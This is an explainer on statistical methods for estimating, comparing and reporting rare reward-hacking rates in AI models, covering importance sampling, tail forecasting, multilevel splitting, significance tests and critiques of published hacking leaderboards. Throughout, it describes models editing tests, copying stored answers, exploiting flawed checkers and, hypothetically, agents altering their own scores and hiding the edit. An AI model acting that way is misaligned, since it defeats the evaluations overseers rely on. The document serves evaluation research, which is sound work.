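If a model hacks in 0.1% of runs, most evaluations will never see it happen. Over 1,000 independent runs, though, the chance of at least one hack is

$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

For small p, the chance of at least one hack in n runs is close to $1-e^{-np}$, so it depends only on the expected number of hacks, np. With a million runs a day, a rate of one in a million gives a 63% chance of at least one hack each day, and 99.9% over a week.

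A clean test record is therefore weak evidence about a larger deployment. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the rate is 0.3%, and at that rate another 1,000 runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one hack. With a uniform prior on the rate, the chance that the next 1,000 runs are all clean is 50%, and the chance that the next 10,000 are all clean is 9%.

These figures assume independent runs. If many runs share a prompt, the expected number of hacks is the same, but the hacks cluster, so the chance of seeing none is higher.

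Ordinary sampling is too expensive for estimating the lowest rates. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs with no reward hacking, which would cost about $315 million at Claude Fable 5.2's average cost per run on OWE-Bench. Researchers have developed several methods that need fewer runs, but have tested them mostly on other rare behaviours, such as harmful answers.

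### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the evaluator runs an altered model that hacks more often than the real one, then corrects for the alteration. If Q(y) is the altered model's probability of producing run y, and P(y) is the real model's, the estimate from N runs is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(y_i)\,\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}$$

where H is 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise. The ratio P/Q is the run's weight. If the altered model produces a certain hack 1,000 times as often as the real one, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a hack. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated studies, as long as the altered model can produce every hack that the real one can.

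In practice the estimate usually comes out too low. Suppose a model edits the tests in 0.01% of runs and copies stored answers in 0.09%, for a total hack rate of 0.1%. The altered model edits the tests half the time but copies answers only once in a million runs. In 99.9% of studies with 1,000 runs, the evaluator sees about 500 test edits, each with a weight of 0.0002, and estimates a rate of 0.01%. In the other 0.1%, one run copies the answers. That run has a weight of 900, which raises the estimate to about 90%. Almost every study therefore underestimates the rate by a factor of ten, even though the average over all studies is exactly 0.1%.

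Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. In a slightly rearranged form,

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{(1-r)+D}{r}$$

where r is the altered model's hack rate and D measures how far its mix of hacks differs from the real model's. In the example r is 50%, which looks excellent, but D is about 405,000. The standard deviation of the estimate is 2.8 percentage points, about 28 times what 1,000 ordinary runs would give. Nothing in a typical sample reveals this, because all 500 observed hacks have the same modest weight. As Yang and colleagues point out, the observed weights can't show that the altered model covers the routes that nobody has seen.

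Long runs make the problem worse because a run's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the real model gives each token 1.01 times the probability that the altered model does, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000.

Importance sampling can still give a valid lower limit. An unbiased estimate that is never negative exceeds 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time, because otherwise its average would be above the true rate. A twentieth of the estimate is therefore a 95% lower limit on the hack rate. No similar argument gives an upper limit, which a safety claim requires.

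### Tests on other rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, introduced this problem for language models. They fed random inputs to small models that always chose the most likely next token, and estimated how often that token would be a particular rare one. They used about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls.

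In Wu and Hilton's comparison, importance sampling beat methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolate into its tail. But before comparing the methods, they adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which also replaced estimates of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the unadjusted estimates and found that importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't make the adjustment, so the unadjusted comparison is closer to real use.

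Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied full answers instead of single tokens in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They asked five models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely token, but answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 random samples. To estimate these probabilities with less sampling, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. Using these versions, they matched the results of ordinary sampling while drawing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

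Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewording could greatly change the risk. For one question, they estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion, and at 0.15% for a reworded version. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings do produce harmful answers, but 10,000 samples are far too few to confirm the tiny probabilities. Part of the 300-million-fold gap may therefore come from routes to a harmful answer that the unsafe model missed.

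Yang and colleagues reached much lower probabilities by training the altered model's weights. Their method needs no examples of the rare event, only a score that rises as the model gets closer to producing it. They tested it on more than 300 events, such as the appearance of particular tokens in text from GPT-2 and Gemma-2. For token events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. But for the rarest events on GPT-2, the margin of error needed to cover 95% of estimates was about 16-fold in either direction.

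None of these three studies of importance sampling tested reward hacking, and none of the methods gives an interval with known coverage. The methods all depend on the altered model producing every important kind of event. That is easier to arrange for a chosen token than for reward hacking, where the likely ways of hacking the reward may be unknown.

### EleutherAI's test on reward hacking

In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tried importance sampling on reward hacks in code, aiming to detect that a model was learning to hack before any hacks appeared. The researchers generated about 1,200 programming problems, each with a flawed checker and a hint about the flaw. One checker, for example, skipped every test if the code contained a certain phrase. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it passed the flawed checker but failed a second, secure one.

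The researchers trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b on programs that exploited 14 kinds of flaw, saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. They then tested the checkpoints on different flaws. They also trained another copy, the donor, to write exploits without reasoning, as a source of likely hacks. When the donor did reason, its reasoning often led to a hack. The researchers gave the opening words of that reasoning to the model under study and let it continue. They weighted each resulting hack by the ratio of the opening's probability under the two models.

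To check the estimates, they also ran the model normally, with 64 attempts per problem at the first five checkpoints in the table and three attempts per problem at the others.

| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Measured hack rate | Estimate ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.0017 |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 0.00001 |
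| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 0.003 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.18 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.7 |

At the first checkpoint, the measured rate was about 100,000 times the estimate. The measured rate is also uncertain, since it comes from two hacks in roughly 10,000 attempts, but that uncertainty can't explain the gap. If the attempts were independent, the exact lower confidence limit for the measured rate is still about 8,000 times the estimate.

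The early estimates were also erratic. The estimate fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15, even though the measured rate rose by half. Each early estimate depended on one to ten successful hacks with very unequal weights. The estimates came within a factor of six of the measured rates only at checkpoint 44, when the model hacked in 6.6% of attempts and ordinary sampling would have worked well. The last three estimates exceeded 100%.

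EleutherAI found the reason for the early failures by searching the reasoning behind ordinary hacks for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the hacks had no such words in their reasoning. The model seemed to be thinking about the problem normally and then writing code that happened to exploit the flaw. The donor's reasoning tended to turn to the exploit within the first few words, so it led the model away from the kind of reasoning that produced most early hacks. By checkpoint 44, only 16.7% of hacks lacked such words, and in the rest the first such word still typically came 41% of the way through the reasoning.

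The estimates seem far too low even if they measured only deliberate hacks and not accidental ones. If the sampled hacks were typical, those with exploit-related words at checkpoint 15 occurred at a rate of about 0.17%, more than 30,000 times the estimate.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. The researchers measured how steeply the estimates rose over the first two or three checkpoints and used the slope to predict which kinds of exploit would later exceed a 10% hack rate. The predictions ranked all six cases that crossed the threshold above all ten that didn't. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, rather than the donor, wrote the opening reasoning, the ranking was close to random.

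EleutherAI considers this test too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models that weren't. The training also used worked examples rather than reinforcement learning, where reward hacking usually develops. EleutherAI concludes that the method can't certify that a training run is unlikely to produce a reward hacker.

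### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A large deployment includes prompts that are riskier than any in the test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how risky they will be by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a smaller sample. For each test prompt x they estimate the probability p(x) that the model shows the behaviour, and convert it to a score:

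$$\psi(x) = -\ln(-\ln p(x))$$

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the upper tail of such scores often has a simple shape. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line:

$$\ln P(\psi(x) > s) \approx a s + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. To forecast the riskiest of n prompts, they find the score that one in n prompts should exceed and convert it back to a probability.

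For example, suppose the line passes through a hack rate of 0.01% for the riskiest prompt in 100 and 0.1% for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, and the line implies that it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is 0.56% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 2.1% for the riskiest in 100,000. If the 0.1% had been 0.05%, the forecast for the riskiest in 100,000 would be 0.56% instead of 2.1%, so a twofold error in the test data can become a nearly fourfold error in the forecast.

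The same line also gives the probability that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour when each is run once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-p(x_i)\bigr)$$

This can be high even when every p(x) is low.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The team also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking and similar answers to multiple-choice questions.

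The experiments did not test reward hacking, which would be harder. In most of them, p(x) was the probability of one fixed text, which software can calculate without sampling. To estimate the probability of a hack, an evaluator has to run each prompt many times. A prompt with no observed hacks has no usable score, so fitting the line requires at least ten prompts that have produced hacks. The highest observed rates will also be high partly by chance, which would push the forecast up.

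Better estimates of p(x) would help, and Angell and colleagues propose getting them by importance sampling. They used their estimates for 30% of a set of reworded questions to predict the worst risk in the other 70%, with good results. However, the set had 25 rewordings of each question, so if they split it at random by rewording, nearly every question would appear in both parts. That would make this an easier test than predicting the risk of new questions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes agents so that forecasts of their highest risk scores become more reliable.

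The extrapolation assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data and that users send the same kinds of prompts as the evaluator. The second assumption is probably weaker. Williams and colleagues' forecast of calculator hacking was far too low, mostly because the simulated environment differed from the real one, and even a perfect model of the tail would not have fixed that. Jones and colleagues also leave uncertainty estimates to future work, so their forecasts have no intervals.

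### Multilevel splitting

A rare event is easier to estimate as a series of less rare steps. If $L_1, \ldots, L_K$ are stages that a run must pass in order, and the last one is the event itself, then

$$P(L_K) = P(L_1)\,P(L_2\mid L_1)\cdots P(L_K\mid L_{K-1})$$

If the event requires passing five stages, each with a 10% chance, its probability is one in 100,000. In multilevel splitting, an evaluator can estimate each 10% from a few hundred runs by copying the runs that pass one stage and continuing the copies from there.

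Parulekar and Liu applied this method to Wu and Hilton's single-token problem. They used a fitted distribution to represent the model's normal internal activations and moved toward activations that produce the rare token. The method avoids most estimates of zero, but it is biased where the tails of the fitted distribution are wrong.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a related method that samples only from the real model. The method starts many responses and gives them equal shares of the total probability. At regular intervals, it groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to lead to the event. It copies responses in groups with few and drops some from groups with many, then adjusts the shares so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is the total share of the finished responses that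 show the event. It is unbiased however the researcher forms the groups, though poorly chosen groups make it noisier.

The new method was tested on toxic stories written by a small model. For one prompt, about a million ordinary samples gave a probability of 1.24 in 100,000 for a toxic story. With 14,336 samples, ordinary sampling would find no toxic stories 84% of the time, while a good version of the new method returned an estimate of zero in only 2.9% of 40 trials. That version's average estimate was 1.29 in 100,000.

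This agreement looks better than it is, because the standard deviation of a single estimate was 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the estimate itself. By Liu and colleagues' own efficiency measure, 14,336 samples were equivalent to about 31,000 ordinary ones, which would contain 0.4 toxic stories on average. Grouping the responses only by how toxic they already were did worse than ordinary sampling. The method also gave fairly accurate estimates for harmful answers from two larger models, but those events were much more common.

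Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate approximately follows a bell curve in large samples. In principle this gives a confidence interval, but the approximation can't be accurate when the standard deviation exceeds the estimate, so the interval's coverage at practical sample sizes is unknown.

Neither method has yet been used to test for reward hacking, and two problems make this difficult. For an agent, copying a partial run means copying the state of its computer as well as its text. The evaluator also needs an early sign that a run is heading for a hack, but in most of the early hacks in EleutherAI's experiment, the model's reasoning showed no such sign.

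### Clean records for multi-step agents

Some hacks take several steps. An agent might have to find the grading code, gain permission to change it, edit its own score and hide the edit. Evaluators can test each step separately by starting the agent from a prepared state, and often every attempt fails. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (October 2026) worked out what a record of only failures can establish about an agent that gets many attempts.

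The main example comes from a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four steps toward implementing a research paper. If all four steps have the same success rate, the exact 97.5% upper limit on that rate after 40 failed attempts is 8.8%. If an agent must pass all four steps in a row, its chance of success is at most 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would give a limit of 8.8%, so testing the steps separately lowers the limit by a factor of about 1,500.

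How quickly the risk adds up depends on what the agent loses when it fails. If p is the success rate per step, k is the number of steps and B is the number of attempts at single steps, then for small risks

$$P(\text{complete}) \approx B p^k \;\text{ if a failure erases all progress}, \qquad \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!} \;\text{ if it erases none}$$

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts an agent with a clean test record could make before its risk of completing the task might exceed 1%. The answer is 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress. The gap widens for larger deployments. To bound the risk for a four-step task below 0.01% over a million attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,200 clean test attempts if failures reset the agent and 16 million if they don't. Coding agents usually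 keep their files after a failed attempt, so the figures for agents that keep their progress may often be the relevant ones.

If this method's assumptions hold, an evaluator who fixes the number of tests in advance will wrongly certify a risky agent at most 2.5% of the time. But the example concerns a dangerous capability, and the study did not apply the method to reward hacking.

The guarantee holds only if there is no other route to the goal and the agent's chance of passing a step in deployment never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. Reward hacking could easily violate the second condition. In the Wordle experiments by Roth and colleagues, models that had hacked once almost always did so again. In the extreme case, an agent decides at the start of each run whether to hack, and in the 8.8% of runs where it decides to, it passes every step. Tests of single steps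 from a fresh start would show a success rate of 8.8% per step, as the calculation assumes, but the chance of a complete hack would be 8.8% instead of 6 in 100,000. Evaluators would have to run the whole sequence to detect the difference.

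## Comparing and reporting low rates

### Fisher's exact test

Suppose model A hacks in none of 40 runs and model B hacks in five of 40. The observed rates are 0% and 12.5%, but with so few hacks the gap could be luck. Fisher's exact test measures how easily luck could produce it. The test takes the total of five hacks in 80 runs as fixed and supposes that both models have the same hack rate. Any five of the 80 runs are then equally likely to be the ones with hacks, and the chance that all five belong to B is

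$$\frac{\binom{40}{5}}{\binom{80}{5}} \approx 0.027$$

Five hacks from A and none from B would have been just as unlikely, so the two-sided p-value is twice this, or 0.055, which is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. With six hacks, the p-value is 0.026. A model therefore needs at least six hacks in 40 runs, a rate of 15%, to differ significantly from a model with none in 40 runs.

The answer is also six hacks for 100 or 10,000 runs per model. Six hacks is a rate of 6% in 100 runs and 0.06% in 10,000.

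If A has a longer record, fewer hacks by B are enough to show a significant difference. Against 400 clean runs of A, two hacks in 40 runs of B give a p-value of 0.008. Developers often have a long record for an older model, so reusing it can save a lot of money, but only if the old runs used the same prompts, tools and detector as the new ones.

In small studies, the test misses most real differences. If the true rates are 1% and 10%, a study with 40 runs per model has only about a 15% chance of a significant result. A finding of no significant difference in such a study is therefore weak evidence that the models have similar rates.

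### Why overlapping intervals don't settle the question

A p-value doesn't show how large a difference might be. For that, Robert Newcombe proposed a method in 1998 that combines the two models' Wilson intervals. Let d be B's observed rate minus A's, and let l and u be the lower and upper Wilson limits for each model. The limits for the difference are

$$d - \sqrt{(\hat p_B - l_B)^2 + (u_A - \hat p_A)^2} \quad\text{and}\quad d + \sqrt{(u_B - \hat p_B)^2 + (\hat p_A - l_A)^2}$$

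The lower limit allows for B's true rate being below its observed rate and A's true rate being above its observed rate. These two errors are independent and unlikely to both be large, so the formula squares them and takes the square root of the sum.

People often skip this step and check whether the two models' intervals overlap. The intervals overlap when d is less than the sum of the two distances under the root. This sum is larger than the root of the summed squares unless one distance is zero, so the overlap check requires a bigger gap than it should. In the table, A has no hacks in 40 runs, so its own interval is 0–8.8%.

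| B's hacks in 40 runs | B's Wilson interval | Overlaps A's? | Newcombe interval for the difference, in points | Fisher p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0–23.1% | Yes | −0.6 to 23.1 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 5.5–26.1% | Yes | 1.3 to 26.1 | 0.055 |
| 6 | 7.1–29.1% | Yes | 3.2 to 29.1 | 0.026 |
| 8 | 10.5–34.8% | No | 7.1 to 34.8 | 0.005 |

With six hacks, the intervals overlap, but the difference is significant by both methods. An evaluator who reports a difference only when the intervals don't overlap is in effect using a significance threshold of about 0.005 instead of 0.05.

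With five hacks, Newcombe's interval excludes zero, but Fisher's test falls just short of significance. Neither is wrong, because Newcombe's method is approximate and Fisher's is conservative. An evaluator should choose which one to rely on before seeing the data.

The interval is also the right tool for assessing a claim that two models are equally safe. If each model has 300 clean runs, Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −1.3 to 1.3 percentage points, so one model could still hack in 1% of runs and the other never. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1 for the same data, but this doesn't prove that the rates are equal. When runs share prompts, the evaluator can replace Wilson's limits in Newcombe's formula with limits that allow for clustering.

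### Runs matched by task and seed

Most evaluations give every model the same tasks. McNemar's test accounts for this pairing, while Fisher's test ignores it. Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 300 tasks once. A hacks on two tasks, and B hacks on the same two and six others.

| | B hacks | B doesn't hack |
|---|---|---|
| A hacks | 2 | 0 |
| A doesn't hack | 6 | 292 |

The 294 tasks where the models behaved alike don't help to tell them apart. If the models were equally prone to hacking, each would have a 1/2 chance of being the one that hacked on any of the other six tasks. The chance that the same model hacked on all six would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, so the p-value is 0.031. Fisher's test on the overall counts, 2 of 300 against 8 of 300, gives 0.11.

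Matching helps here because both models hacked on the same vulnerable tasks. If A's two hacks had been on tasks where B didn't hack, the split would be eight to two and McNemar's p-value would also be 0.11. Matching therefore does little harm even when it doesn't help. The comparison of BaitBench runs with and without a validity rule was of this kind.

A shared seed can fix the generated data set or the place where a file is hidden, but chance variation within each run remains because the seed can't line up the random choices of two different models. If each model attempts each task several times, pairing first run with first run is arbitrary, and pairs from one task aren't independent. A simple remedy, called a sign test, is to note which model hacked more often on each task, drop the ties, and apply the same coin-toss calculation to the remaining tasks.

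### How many runs a comparison needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two true rates at the usual threshold, an evaluator needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\bigr]}{(p_B-p_A)^2}$$

runs per model. The 1.96 sets the threshold and the 0.84 sets the 80%.

| True rates | Runs per model | Expected hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 22 and 43 |
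| 1% and 5% | 280 | 3 and 14 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |

Detecting a doubling of the hack rate takes about 70 hacks in total, however low the rates are. Fisher's test is stricter than the formula, so it needs about 2,500 runs per model to separate 1% from 2%. At OWE-Bench's average costs, even 2,300 runs would cost about $240,000 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $540,000 for GPT-6 Astra.

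False alarms make two low rates harder to compare because they add nearly the same amount to both. With the detector from the earlier example (90% sensitivity and 98% specificity), true rates of 1% and 2% become flagged rates of 2.9% and 3.8%. Telling these flagged rates apart takes about 6,500 runs per model unless a person checks the flags.

Missed hacks can be a bigger problem for a comparison than for a single rate, because a monitor may miss more of one model's hacks than the other's. Suppose two models both hack in 3% of runs, but the monitor catches 90% of the first model's hacks and 45% of the second's. The second model then appears to hack half as often. This could easily happen if one model writes out its reasoning and the other rarely does. More runs would make the false difference more statistically significant.

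### Many models and early stopping

A ranking of 20 models contains 190 pairs. If all 20 had the same hack rate and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false positive, nine or ten pairs would differ significantly on average. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 190 comparisons the threshold is 0.00026, and a model with 40 runs would need 12 hacks instead of six to differ significantly from one with none. An evaluator who decides in advance to compare 19 models with one reference model makes only 19 comparisons, so nine hacks are enough.

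Models can rank differently even when their true hacking rates are the same. Suppose ten models each have a true rate of 1% and each gets 125 runs. There is a 96% chance that at least one model never hacks in its runs, and a 75% chance that at least one has an observed rate of 2.4% or more. A new set of runs would put the models in a different order.

Stopping rules cause a similar problem. Running a model until its first hack biases its estimated rate upward, so it would look worse than a model with the same true rate tested on a fixed number of runs. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval remains valid but is wider than necessary. If the first hack comes on run 30, the correct interval for a study that stops there is 0.08% to 11.9%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval for one hack in 30 runs is 0.08% to 17.2%.

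The reverse habit, restarting the count whenever a hack appears and publishing the first unbroken streak of 300 clean runs, is more dangerous. Any model that sometimes behaves well will eventually produce such a streak. A model with a true rate of 1% needs about 1,900 runs on average, so the team could report "0 of 300", with an upper bound of 1%, after seeing about 19 hacks. Restarting is reasonable if the team has fixed the exploit in between, because the earlier runs then describe a different setup, but the report should still mention them.

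### The Gray Swan ranking

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public ranking that lists reward-hacking rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The main page doesn't give the number of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant ran five times. If each scenario had one variant, that would make 125 runs per model. The table tests this guess against some of the published rates.

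| Model | Published rate | Hacks this would mean in 125 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 5.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 10.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 23.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 63.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 78.5 |

Only two of the eight rates match a whole number of hacks, even after allowing for rounding. Some scenarios probably have several variants and so more than five runs. In that case even Astra's count is unclear. Its average of 0.8% means the 25 scenario rates add up to about 20%, which could be one hack in a scenario with five runs or three hacks in a scenario with 15. The real counts may be in the full data, which Faisal writes are free to download by model and environment.

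If Astra hacked once in 125 independent runs, its Wilson interval is 0.14% to 4.4%, which includes Fable's published rate. If Fable's count was five, Fisher's p-value is 0.21 and the Newcombe interval for the difference is −1.1 to 8.3 percentage points. Fable's true rate could be from about half of Astra's to more than 200 times as high. Under these assumptions, the ranking doesn't establish that Astra cheats less than Fable, though that is the better guess. About 340 runs per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

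The gap between Astra and Gemini 4 Neon is more convincing. Astra hacked once and Gemini 4 Neon ten times, which gives a p-value of 0.01. That is still above the threshold of 0.0026, which corrects for comparing the leader with 19 other models. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in more than half of their runs, are far worse than Astra by any method.

Faisal publishes one interval, 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. 140 independent runs would produce an interval about this wide, so an effective sample size of 125 can't be far off. Astra's 0.8% lies just below Opus's interval, but this doesn't settle the comparison, because 0.8% is itself an estimate with a wide interval.

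News reports have also changed the unit. Faisal writes that Astra gamed the system in 0.8% of scenarios, but with 25 scenarios the smallest possible share above zero is 4%. The Gray Swan (2026) press release gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for the OpenAI and Anthropic models it describes as having the lowest rates. The bottom of that range is below Astra's 0.8%, and the top is above Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%, so the release may have used an earlier version of the results. The 0.1-point gap between 0.7% and 0.8% is less than one run in 125 and is not statistically meaningful, but it shows why every figure from a changing ranking needs a date.

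CheatBench, a test run by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, ranks the leading models differently from Gray Swan. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench, at 11%, and the next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time. Any OpenAI model in that ranking must therefore have cheated at least 39% of the time, whereas OpenAI's models hold the top four places in Gray Swan's ranking. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a contrast that large. The two tests differ in their tasks and in the ways a model can cheat, and the model versions may differ too. The wording of the prompts may also matter, since Mantas Mazeika, who helped to create CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage these tendencies.

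### TextArena and the Reward Hacking Benchmark

Readers can often infer the sample size behind published rates from the smallest difference between them. In Hack-Verifiable TextArena, the column for reading a solution file is based on 55 runs per model, so one hack changes a model's rate by 1.8 percentage points. An entry of 0% appears to mean 0 of 55 runs, and 1.8% appears to mean 1 of 55. The Wilson intervals for these two rates are 0–6.5% and 0.3–9.6%, and the models' ranking depends on a single run.

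GPT-5.4's 0% in that column isn't significantly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 7.2% either. Gemini's rate is about four hacks in 55 runs, which gives a p-value of 0.12. A model needs six hacks, or 10.9%, to differ significantly from a model with none, and more if the hacks cluster in a few games. Neither 7.2% nor GLM-5.1's 10% matches a whole number of hacks out of 55, so some models may have had fewer valid runs. The bug column has only 25 runs per model, so one run changes a model's rate by four percentage points.

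Of the five models compared earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs least often and inserted text into its opponent's view most often. Larger samples wouldn't remove that reversal, so an overall ranking of the models would depend on how it weighted the exploits.

In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, all 13 models Thaman tested hacked more on the hard tier of tasks than on the standard tier, but most of the increases from low rates are too small to be statistically significant individually. If each model had about 275 independent observations per tier, Claude Sonnet 4.5's increase from 0% to 1.8% would be five hacks against none, with a p-value of 0.06. Claude Opus 4.5's increase would be about three hacks against none, with a p-value of 0.25. The increases for o3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from rates above 10%, would both have p-values near 0.01.

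A sign test across the models pools this weak evidence and gives a two-sided p-value of 1 in 4,096. But the test wrongly treats the models as 13 independent coin tosses. All of them attempted tasks from the same four families, so one unusually tempting hard task could raise many rates together. Thaman's models also come from only four developers. In the extreme case where all of a developer's models move together, there are only four independent tosses, and the p-value is 0.125. The right p-value is surely somewhere between these two. The larger individual rises support the same conclusion, so the general claim still looks sound for tasks like these.

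The sign test counts each rise equally, but which rise is largest depends on whether you compare differences or ratios. DeepSeek-V3 went from 0.6% to 3.9% and DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 13.9% to 22.3%. The second rise is larger in percentage points (8.4 against 3.3), but the first is larger as a ratio (6.5-fold against 1.6-fold). For low rates, the ratio is usually more striking than the difference, and also less certain because its denominator is based on only a few hacks. Reporting both rates with their counts lets readers calculate either measure.

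### What a complete report contains

These rankings are hard to interpret mostly because they omit counts and definitions that the evaluators must have had. The table lists what a reader needs to check a low rate or compare it with another.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Counts | Hacks and runs as whole numbers, for each model and condition, with any excluded runs and the reason |
| Unit of observation | Whether one observation is an action, a run, a conversation or a task, and how many runs share each prompt |
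| Prompts | How many there were, who chose them and how, and the exact wording, including any rule against cheating |
| Settings | Model version and date, temperature, tools, limits on length, and whether the prompt mentioned monitoring |
| Opportunity | Which tasks had a known exploit, and whether any other model used it |
| Detector | The definition of a hack, who or what applied it, and how many known hacks and honest runs it got right in an audit |
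| Interval | The method, the confidence level, whether it is one-sided, and how it treats runs that share a prompt |
| Plan | How the evaluator fixed the number of runs, and how many comparisons the study made |
| Population | The tasks and conditions to which the rate is meant to apply |

Researchers can easily leave out the unit of observation because it seems obvious to them. UK AISI's monitor, for example, labels both individual actions and whole runs, so the same transcripts could produce two very different percentages.

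Hamin and Edelman set a good example in describing the population behind their figures. They note that their benchmarks had different sets of models and different numbers of samples per task. They also describe their cheating figures as detections by their current tool, not as absolute claims about any model.

A file with one line per run, giving the model, prompt, seed and verdict, would be better than any summary. Other researchers could then match runs between models, calculate clustered intervals or apply a stricter definition of a hack.

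### One result, written twice

Here is an invented result, first as a launch announcement might give it:

> Model M no longer hacks its rewards. In 300 test runs, its hack rate was 0% (95% confidence interval 0–0%), down from 1.3% for the previous version.

The interval is a Wald interval, so its zero width means nothing. The "1.3%" is four hacks, and the announcement leaves out the prompts, the detector and the chance that anything was missed. The same result could read as follows:

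> The team tested version 2 of Model M on 100 prompts drawn at random from the 2,400 coding tasks in its internal suite. It ran each prompt three times at a temperature of 1, with the same standing instructions as customers' sessions, which don't mention cheating or monitoring. The team chose the number of runs in advance and excluded none. It counted any attempt to pass the tests without solving the task, successful or not. A language model read all 300 transcripts and a person reviewed the ones it flagged. They found no hacks. In an earlier audit on similar transcripts, this procedure caught 45 of 50 known hacks. Counting each prompt once and allowing for missed hacks, the average hack rate over the suite is below 4.6%, with at least 95% confidence (exact limits). If the three runs of each prompt were independent, the limit would be 1.6%. Other models have hacked on 60 of the 100 prompts,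 and for prompts of that kind the limit is 7.6%. Version 1 hacked on four of the same 100 prompts, once each. Version 2's lower count could be due to chance (exact McNemar test by prompt, p = 0.125). The team did not test other kinds of work or sessions of more than 50 tool calls.

A headline is too short to include all this, but it can still be accurate: "No hacks found in 300 runs of 100 coding prompts; average rate probably below 5%."
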